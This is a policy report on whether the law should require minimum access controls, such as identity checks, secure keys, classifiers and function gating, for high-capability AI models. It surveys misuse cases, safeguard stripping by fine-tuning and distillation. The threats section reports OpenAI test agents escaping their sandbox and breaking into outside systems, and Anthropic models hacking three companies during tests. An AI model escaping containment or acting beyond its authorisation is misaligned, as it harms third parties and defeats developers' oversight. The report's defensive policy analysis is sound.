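# Mandatory Minimum Security and Access Controls for High-Capability AI Models

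## What access to a model is, and the controls now in use

Mandatory minimum access controls are proposed legal requirements for companies that offer high-capability AI models, meaning those able to give real help with serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or making biological weapons. Before anyone could use such a model, the company would have to meet a fixed standard for checking who its customers are, securing their accounts and connections, and reserving dangerous functions for users it has approved. The largest developers already do much of this voluntarily. People disagree about whether the law should require every provider to do it, and how much it should require.

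An access control is any measure that decides who may use a model, which functions they may use, and on what conditions. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Access controls are possible because the weights of most of the strongest models stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates. The customer sends text and gets text back, but never receives the weights. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is that network together with an interface, filters and a setting in which people use it. One model can be part of many systems with different risks. Most access controls belong to the system, so a copy of the weights alone does not include them.

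### The path of a request

An engineer at a small software firm who wants a model to look for flaws in her company's code needs an account. The provider may ask for only an email address and a payment card, or it may ask for a passport. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business and found that all four tie requests to an authenticated account. That falls short of a full know-your-customer check, which requires a provider to establish who a customer is, and often what they want the service for, before serving them.

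Her software then has to reach the model. Business customters typically use the API, the interface through which a customer's program sends requests to a model on the provider's servers. Each request carries a credential, often a key, which is a long secret string that identifies the account to bill and the permissions that apply. The servers check the key but not who is using it, so anyone who copies the key gets the account's permissions. Providers can reduce this risk. According to Ansari's survey, OpenAI lets enterprise customers limit requests to listed network addresses and supports mutual TLS, in which the customer's machine and the server each present a certificate to the other. A verified channel is a route on which both the user and the connection have passed such a check.

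The provider also limits how many requests each customer can send. In May 2026, Anthropic allowed its lowest tier of API customers 50 requests a minute and its Tier 4 customers 4,000, according to the documents that Ansari archived. OpenAI customers moved up through comparable tiers by spending, with thresholds between $5 and $1,000. Because these tiers depended on spending, a high allowance at OpenAI was poor evidence of who owned the account.

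Customers sometimes reach a model through a company that did not make it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models through their own clouds, and many software companies build products on an API and serve customers of their own. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for security professionals, partly closes this gap between developer and customer by requiring cloud customers to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account before they can apply. OpenAI forbids members of Daybreak, its equivalent scheme, to resell their access or pass it on to outside users.

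Before the text reaches the model, a classifier may inspect it. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those of a forbidden kind. The four companies in Ansari's survey had built this layer in four different ways:

- Amazon sells a filter that the customer configures.
- Google lets customers set the blocking threshold for four categories of harm and keeps its filter for child abuse material fixed.
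- OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers may call themselves, besides running monitors of its own.
- Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers.

A law that merely told providers to "have a filter" would leave open who controls the setting.

No filter can determine a user's purpose from the wording of a request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to repair a program or to break into one. This ambiguity is the main reason providers have started to check who their users are.

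Developers also train the model itself to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model answer anyway. If the model can also act, by running code or editing files, the provider or the customer can restrict which actions it may take and confine them to a sealed-off environment.

The model's answer may pass through a second classifier before it reaches the user, and the provider stores a record. At the time of Ansari's survey, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google kept its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain designated models. Some customers can arrange for no retention. Without logs, a provider can still block a single request, but it cannot later discover that forty harmless-looking requests added up to an attack. A provider that finds abuse can slow, suspend or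 close the account, and it can retire a model for everyone.

Ansari counts twenty mechanisms of this kind and judges that fifteen already rely on commercial components in production. By that count, a legal floor would require little new technology. However, Ansari rated whether the components exist, not whether they withstand attack, and a second person checked only seven of the twenty ratings. Ansari also found no mechanism adequate when a capable state runs the model itself.

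### Forms of access

The engineer's request went through an API. People also reach models in other ways, and the provider's ability to reverse a decision to grant access depends on the method.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the provider can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Put questions to the model on the provider's own site or app | The account, any single function, the model |
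| API | Build the model into other software and send requests automatically | The key, the account, the permitted volume, the model |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train a customised version on examples of the user's choosing, on the provider's servers | The customised version and permission to make more |
| Restricted preview | Use a model, or a less filtered version of one, that the public cannot get | Membership, and all access with it |
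| Downloaded weights | Run, alter and redistribute a copy on any suitable computer | Nothing, as far as that copy goes |

The last row describes an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host loses all of these abilities over a copy that someone has downloaded. Toh and Jain are arguing that regulators should keep the strongest models off public download, but this part of their argument is close to plain description. They also acknowledge benefits of openness, including private use on one's own machines, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies.

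Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can weaken a model's trained refusals. It can be done on downloaded weights or through a provider's API. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They cite another in which Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning API. In the second case, the altered model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can shut it down if its monitoring covers the signs of such an attack.

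Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, is an example of the narrowest kind of restricted preview. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else yet had safeguards robust enough for a wider release. A company can also put the model inside a tool built for one job. Business customers can run the later Mythos 5 in a product that scans their code and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

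Withdrawing access, in any form, affects only future use. If a provider closes an account on Tuesday, the user still has the attack code that the model wrote on Monday.

### Proofing, authentication and authorisation

A hotel guest shows a passport at the front desk, then uses a key card upstairs. The card opens room 214 and the gym, but not room 215.

The passport check is identity proofing, which establishes that a person or organisation is who they claim to be, usually once, at enrolment. The card in the lock is authentication, which shows at each login or request that the user is the one who enrolled. The list of doors is authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated user may do. A hotel can get any one of these right and still let a thief into a room. If a guest drops the card in the lobby, whoever finds it can use it, however careful the passport check was. If the passport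 was forged, a working lock will still admit the impostor. If every card opens every door, careful checks at the desk and working locks do little to keep guests out of each other's rooms.

Anthropic's scheme for security professionals includes proofing, authentication and authorisation. For proofing, an individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. For authentication, Anthropic asks customers to use multi-factor login, which requires a second proof besides the password, and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. For authorisation, the last step, an administrator on Anthropic's business products must assign the approved level of access to a particular role or workspace before it takes effect for anyone. OpenAI goes one step further and leaves the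 extra capability off, even for an approved customer, until an administrator enables it and the user switches it on for the specific request.

A statute that required providers to "verify their users" could mean a passport check at sign-up, a hardware key at every login, or a list of approved people for each dangerous function. These measures cost different amounts and stop different attackers.

### What a minimum standard is

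A minimum standard is a set of controls that every provider covered by the rule must have in place to offer the model, whatever its own view of the risk. Best practice is what the most careful providers do, and it may be much stricter. A minimum standard changes little for a company that already exceeds it. It affects companies that fall short, and any company tempted to weaken its controls when a competitor does.

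In October 2026, Anthropic's entry level for security work required customers to use multi-factor login and follow the seven-day limit on keys. Anthropic recommended, but did not require, that they replace stored keys with short-lived credentials issued through their own identity systems. From 15 December 2026, customers can no longer use long-lived keys, and their login must resist phishing, so that a fake website cannot capture it. The recommendation became a requirement in about ten weeks. A legislature would struggle to move that fast, which is one reason drafters argue over how much detail belongs in a statute.

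Outsiders must also be able to check whether a developer meets a minimum standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies that developers publish, quotes one developer's promise of secure API keys, customer screening for heavy users and limits on requests. The graders gave that policy 0 per cent for proof that its containment measures would suffice, because it described no process for determining whether they would.

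### How providers limit their strongest functions today

For cyber work, the two companies with the most developed schemes block by default and make exceptions for vetted users. Anthropic's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and approved professionals get fewer blocks. Ordinary users can still get help with some tasks, including code review, patching known problems and searching their own source code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), so the engineer would probably get her answer. OpenAI runs a similar trusted-access programme. It first released GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised hacking model, to only some of the customers it had already approved for advanced security work, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6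 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported. In biology, the main barrier is the classifier, and Anthropic has run classifiers against help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons on its strongest models since May 2025.

In the United States, companies mostly choose these limits themselves. Federal safeguards remain largely voluntary, and bills in Congress that would make them mandatory have not become law, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. State laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June 2026, however, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a presidential directive against their use by foreign nationals, and OpenAI held back a release at the administration's request, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest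 ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who wants to make such practices a legal minimum, or to judge a proposal to do so, has to answer these questions, and the answers to the early ones limit the answers to the later ones.

1. Who is the attacker, what can they do, and by which route would they come? Which of those routes can an access rule close?
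2. Do voluntary controls already do enough?
3. Which models, and which of their functions, should the rule cover?
4. How much must a customer prove about who they are and what they want the model for?
5. How must providers and customers protect accounts, connections and the stored weights?
6. Which functions should stay off by default, who may have them switched on, and what should the provider watch for afterwards?
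7. Who writes the detail, who enforces it, and what happens to a provider that falls short?
8. What did the June 2026 order show about a government that restricts access directly, and by nationality?
9. What does the rule cost in money and privacy, and how many users, harmless or not, will move to a service it does not reach?
10. Does the evidence justify compulsion, and for which of these controls?

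## Which threats an access rule can and cannot stop

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and which route they would take. For an access rule, the route matters most because each control protects only one part of the path to the model.

Investigators used to infer a lot about attackers from the quality of their work, because few groups outside governments could run large, careful intrusions. Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. A lone activist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A provider therefore cannot tell from an attack's sophistication what kind of attacker is behind it or which control failed.

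### Seven threats and their routes

Most of the recent cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, not typical ones, and could report only what it caught. It also runs the kind of vetted-access scheme its report recommends.

The simplest threat is a low-skilled person who opens an ordinary account and asks for help with something they could not do alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The controls suited to this threat are classifiers and function gating, which reserves dangerous functions for approved users or purposes.

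Skilled criminals could do much of their work without a model, but they use one to work faster and attack more victims. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used Claude in a string of break-ins. In one, they took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company. In another, they went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Function gating can withhold the most useful hacking help from such people if vetting keeps them off the approved list.

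State groups have more money and patience, and can give their staff false identities or respectable employers. One group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic also found that virologists with ties to civilian and military institutes were reaching Claude through a platform that hid their location. One request concerned a grant application for research into making a virus spread more easily. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Gating and vetting are again the relevant controls, but the applicant may have a real laboratory and job.

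A competitor may want the model's abilities for its own product. It can get them through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another and requires only a large number of questions and a record of the answers. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran the largest such campaign Anthropic has measured, using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort of this kind, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. These accusations come from the companies' American rivals and the US government. The most direct defence is to limit the whole model to known customers.

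An attacker with stolen credentials does not need an account of their own. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so its requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners. The controls for this kind of attack are secure logins, short-lived keys and limits on where a key works.

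Someone who takes the weights bypasses the provider's service, so only security around the stored weights, and around the staff who can reach them, addresses this threat. Hurel and colleagues give two related cases, though neither is a clear theft of a closed model's weights. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over trade secrets about the data-centre platform on which Google trains its models.

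The remaining threat comes from a developer's own agents rather than an outside attacker. These agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, and they may act beyond what the developer authorised, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The developer has to contain and supervise them because nobody else is in a position to.

### The threats set against the controls

In the table, "yes" means the control blocks the route if the provider runs it well, "late" means it usually works only after some harm has occurred, and "doubtful" means the evidence is mixed.

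| Threat and route | Customer check | Account and connection security | Function gating and classifiers | Monitoring of customers' use | Best-fitting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled individual with their own account | Doubtful | No | Yes | Late | Gating and classifiers |
| Skilled criminal with their own or bought accounts | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Late | Gating, with vetting |
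| State group using cover identities or resellers | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Late | Gating, with vetting of institutions |
| Competitor copying the model through its outputs | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Late | Limiting the whole model to known customers |
| Thief of credentials | No | Yes | Doubtful | Late | Account and connection security |
| Thief or insider who takes the weights | No | No | No | No | Security of the stored weights |
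| Developer's own agents | No | No | No | No | Containment and supervision of internal use |

A law could require perfect customer checks, logins and filters without reducing either of the threats in the last two rows.

Much of the doubt in the upper rows comes from a conflict of aims. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Toner (2026) described the leading companies' layered defences against misuse as having "mixed success". She added that companies must trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Quick sign-up and weak checks both help sales.

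### Where customer checks are doubtful

A novice with a valid passport and no criminal record will pass an identity check. The check may deter him because it links his name to his requests, but none of the cases shows how much. It is more effective when it guards particular functions, because he cannot show a professional reason for needing them. He could also buy access from a reseller, though this is risky. One group sold cheap "Claude" access that was really a different model and also stole its buyers' Anthropic credentials.

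Skilled criminals can get round identity and reputation checks. The criminal who went after AI companies in 2026 also kept a stock of accounts that had already passed automated identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Those payments would have looked like references on an application for security work. Checks still make lost accounts harder to replace, because a criminal may need a plausible company and a three-week wait to get another one, rather than just a new email address.

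Members of state groups may look harmless even when they identify themselves truthfully. Anthropic traced a Chinese-speaking espionage operation against about fifty organisations to a team that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. From their names and occupations alone, they would have looked like two computing students. Their location would have excluded them, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the attackers in these cases routinely disguised where they were.

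Bans did not keep the virologists' platform out for long either. Anthropic closed its accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. This is good evidence against light checks but weaker evidence against strict ones, since consumer subscriptions require little proof of identity. The criminal who attacked AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is a single case, reported by the company whose defences were at stake, but it suggests that a short list of known users is harder to join than a mass service.

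Resellers weaken the check further, because the provider's customer is the reseller rather than the person using the model. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated people, one of whom used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Identity proofing at Anthropic's sign-up page could at best have identified the relay's operator. A rule meant to reach the people using the model has to bind whoever passes access on to them.

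The same weakness applies to a competitor distilling a model, who can spread the work over false accounts and resellers. But distillation requires heavy use, so checking only heavy users would cover much of the problem without affecting most people. Securing accounts and connections would cut off the distillation that relies on stolen keys, but it would not stop false accounts, which have valid credentials of their own.

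### Where function gating is doubtful

The criminals in Anthropic's report relied on familiar kinds of attack and used the model mainly to sort stolen data, write scripts and navigate unfamiliar systems. A rule that restricts writing new attack code leaves most of that help available, because honest administrators ask for the same help every day.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have its strongest cyber safeguards. Every cyber case it described involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have got what they needed from less guarded models, or they may have misused Fable and Mythos without Anthropic noticing. We cannot tell which from Anthropic's report. In any case, a law that covered only Fable and Mythos would not have covered any of the cyber operations Anthropic described.

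The classifiers' effects differed more clearly in the biology cases. They kept a researcher studying highly dangerous bird flu away from the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. The classifiers barely hindered two other researchers, who were redesigning venoms and toxins. Anthropic had built the safeguard to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these two were experts working on new compounds that might become painkillers.

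Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, since a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in work that has both good and bad uses. The conclusion about classifiers is well supported, but the case for vetting is less complete. These people were working scientists, some of them on state-supported programmes, and many of their credentials would have been genuine. Anyone vetting them would have had to judge the institute and the government behind it, which is harder than checking a passport, and a private company may lack both the information and the authority to do it.

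When one company restricts access, users can also turn to other companies' models. When Claude refused questions from the virologists' platform, the platform's developer arranged to send them to models with weaker safeguards. Supporters of compulsion can fairly cite this as a reason to bind every provider, but only to the extent that the law can reach the more permissive models.

Gating individual functions is a poor defence against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The competitor's questions are about programming and reasoning, which no provider would block. According to Anthropic's research, a model trained on such answers can still gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers contain little about either subject, and the original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"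 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said distillation campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Keeping the whole model from the public looks more effective. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the general public could use.

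Restricting some functions to approved users makes those users' keys more valuable to thieves. A key stolen from an approved security firm may unlock restricted functions that an ordinary customer's key would not, and each approved key is worth more when the approved group is smaller. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. This is a good reason to require stronger logins from approved users than from everyone else.

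### Why monitoring comes late

The attackers moved faster than the provider. A single breach could take two or three hours, while ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen API key for roughly three weeks and the activist's campaign lasted a month.

Slower harms leave more time for detection. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the research plan to be in its very early phases. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such monitoring can give a government early warning of a programme that would need months or years in a laboratory, but it cannot give an airline early warning of a theft that takes only a few hours.

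### Why the last two rows are out of reach

A provider has no more control over a stolen copy of the weights than over a published one. Vetting recipients is a poor substitute for keeping the weights in-house, as the LLaMA leak shows. Meta had approved the researchers who received the model, but a single leaked copy was enough for it to lose control of the weights.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when an outside tester can only query a model, and high when the tester can read its internals. They call these ratings indicative. Their study drew on expert workshops, had Google's support and covered only outside evaluators of closed models, so it suggests which kinds of access are more dangerous but doesn't measure how often thefts happen. It does support making weight security a separate duty from anything a customer has to prove.

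The row on agents is based on events in July 2026, which *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes. During a test at OpenAI, agents running on two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, left their sealed-off environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew the source. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July and said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

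A customer check could not have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI itself. Requiring the public service's safeguards would not have been a simple fix either. Hurel and colleagues explain that evaluators sometimes need to learn what a model can do before the developer adds protections. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar incident, in which its models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

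Two bills from the same month show how a legislature might approach the problem. Senator Mark Warner proposed a framework for testing the strongest models before release. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed that developers keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down such models. The ability to shut a model down would apply directly to an escaped agent. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so a duty to test would need to come with a duty to contain the test.

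### Four questions for any precedent

Supporters of access rules often cite other fields where governments or industries have made security checks compulsory. Such a precedent is useful only if the threat in that field resembles the one in AI. The cases above suggest four questions.

1. **Is the attacker an outsider or the customer?** The activist with stolen keys was an outsider to somebody else's account, and the ransomware seller was using the model himself. A measure that protects an honest customer from the activist may do nothing about the seller.
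2. **Is failure visible soon enough to correct the rule?** If failures come to light within weeks, a legislature can start with a rough rule and mend it. Misuse in a laboratory might produce no outward sign for years, so the rule would have to be nearly right from the start.
3. **Is an unrestricted substitute available?** The virologists' platform sent refused questions elsewhere. A restriction then mostly moves the harm, unless the substitute is clearly worse or harder to get.
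4. **Is the harm bounded and reversible?** A bank can refund a fraudulent payment, but an airline cannot make its passengers' records private again, and nobody can recall an epidemic. Where losses are small and repairable, a control that stops nine attempts in ten is worth having. Where one success could be a catastrophe, the tenth attempt may matter more than the other nine.

Web encryption is a convenient first test case. In about two decades, it went from an extra for banks and shops to standard on websites. When a woman opens her bank's website in a café, a certificate lets her browser confirm that the site belongs to the bank, and encryption prevents anyone else on the café's network from reading or changing what she and the bank send each other.

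The attacker in this story is an outsider. The woman and the bank both want the protection, and neither is trying to use it to harm anyone.

Failures in web encryption are fairly easy to see. Browsers warn users about expired certificates, and anyone can check from outside whether a site uses encryption. A fraudulently obtained certificate is harder to notice, but people find ordinary lapses quickly, and browser makers and site owners can correct them.

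A website that adopts encryption protects its own users even if other sites don't, because an eavesdropper who wants a particular customer's bank password won't find it on some other, unencrypted site. Access controls on a single AI model give less protection against someone who wants attack code, because that person can use any other model able to write it.

The harm from eavesdropping is usually limited, because the eavesdropper gets only what travels over the connection he has broken into. The victim can change her password and her bank can replace her card, but neither can undo the exposure of a private message.

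These answers closely match one row of the table, the credential thief. There too, an honest customer and an honest provider want to keep out a third party, and the success of encryption is a fair argument for requiring both to secure their connections.

The benefits of encrypted connections are not an argument for customer checks, because a criminal with a valid account gets the same protection as any other customer. The connection delivers the model's answer to him intact and prevents anyone but him and the provider from reading it. Evidence about dishonest customers has to come from trades in which the seller has reason to suspect the buyer, such as banking and the sale of synthetic DNA.

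## Whether voluntary controls are enough

When a criminal uses an AI model to steal an airline's passenger records, the airline and its passengers may have no contract with the model's provider and no say in how carefully it checks its customers. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost of a sale that falls on people outside it. The provider collects the criminal's subscription fee, while the airline and its passengers bear most of the damage.

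Supporters of mandatory controls argue that a provider that looks only at its own profits will spend less on access controls than the public would want, because most of the benefit goes to others. They also argue that careful providers lose customers to careless ones, and that attackers go wherever the checks are weakest.

### A careful firm and a careless one

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar models, and each chooses strict or light controls. If they choose the same controls, they split the market and each earns 10 in revenue. Strict controls cost a firm 1 to run. If only one firm is strict, it loses 3 in revenue to the other, because some customers dislike uploading a passport or having requests blocked. Each firm with light controls causes incidents that damage trust in the whole industry, which costs each firm 2. In each cell, A's profit comes first.

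| | B strict | B light |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 9, 9 | 4, 11 |
| **A light** | 11, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B is strict, A earns 11 with light controls and 9 with strict ones. If B is light, A earns 6 with light controls and 4 with strict ones. A therefore earns more with light controls whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose light controls and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 9 each if both had been strict. A law requiring both to be strict would raise their profits, which is one reason a company might ask for regulation. The table leaves out the airline and everyone else outside the market. Suppose each firm with light controls costs them a further 8.

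The numbers are invented, and the result depends on four assumptions:

- **Customers switch.** If the customers who left a strict firm were worth less than 1, strict controls would pay.
- **The careless firm escapes most of the bill.** If courts or insurers made it pay more than 2 of the 8 it costs outsiders, strict controls would again pay.
- **The firms cannot make a bargain stick.** Rivals who deal with each other for years might agree to stay strict, each threatening to relax if the other does.
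- **The law reaches both firms.** If it binds only A, it lowers A's profit from 6 to 4 and sends customers to B.

The assumption about switching is more plausible for some controls than others. A passport check at sign-up inconveniences every customer, while a block on writing attack code affects only the few who ask for it. Competition should therefore weaken universal identity checks sooner than it weakens limits on particular functions.

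Attackers also look for a provider that will answer them, much as the virologists' platform rerouted refused questions. The safety of third parties therefore depends heavily on the most permissive provider with a capable model, and further improvements by the strictest provider add little. This is a good argument for a common minimum standard, provided that it covers the most permissive provider.

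### What providers did without a law

In 2026 two leading developers held back their best models without a statute requiring it, contrary to the table's logic. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was adding 150 organisations to the small group with access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI also restricted its cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, but planned to admit many more people. According to Axios, it intended to expand its vetted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and to reserve the most permissive model for the highest tier of verification. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to anyone "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

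So two companies facing similar risks set very different limits. Their models may not have been equally dangerous, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI was careless. Restraint may also have cost both companies less than the table assumes, since such models need a lot of computing power and not every customer would pay for it.

AI companies have sometimes raised their standards by imitating one another. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same.

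Other providers' practice varies widely.

| Provider | Checks on users | Limits on cyber and biology help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Photo ID or company documents for approved security work | Blocks most cyber work by default and runs classifiers against biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users |
| OpenAI | Identity checks, with more capability at higher tiers | Reserves its most permissive cyber models for vetted users |
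| Google | An authenticated account | Lets business customers adjust filters for four categories of harm |
| xAI | None promised in the White House accord | Promises in the accord to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| Meta (open-weight models) | None on a downloaded copy | Whatever the person running the copy keeps |
| Z.ai, China (GLM 5.2) | None on a downloaded copy | Whatever the person running the copy keeps |

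The Google entry describes the business service Ansari surveyed, and Google may screen its strongest models in other ways. The xAI entry records a promise, which is weaker evidence than a working control.

The differences between these companies partly reflect a real disagreement about openness. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than a dozen other companies urged the Trump administration to preserve access to open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models. They also had a good example of defensive use, because GLM 5.2 had helped contain the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. However, both defenders and attackers could use the model without anyone's approval.

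### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic provided the clearest case of a developer citing competition as a reason to promise less. Its safety framework had implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that pledge and argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

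Anthropic's old pledge was less firm than many people thought. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. A later version let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

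Observers still disagree about how bad the change was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

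Anthropic still promises to keep its access controls whatever its competitors do. These are its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and its controls on the trusted users it exempts from them. The company no longer promises to take two more expensive steps alone, namely pausing and protecting its weights against the most capable state thieves. Version 3.0 also removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category.

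This is mixed evidence for making controls mandatory. A company gave up its most demanding promises and cited competition, as the payoff table would predict. But it kept the controls that a minimum access standard would require. Its policy also says that the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

### The White House accord

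On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures.

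The text, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator, independent of the company, checks them again.
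4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers sets rules for who may use a model. A company could sell its strongest cyber functions to anyone and still keep every promise in the accord, as long as its monitoring and audits were in order.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as a contract or a statute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord may still have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might punish companies that break a public promise. This would apply only to promises a company has made, and the accord contains none about customers.

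After a meeting with the accord's signers on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. The published summary calls these standards internal, so they may differ from company to company.

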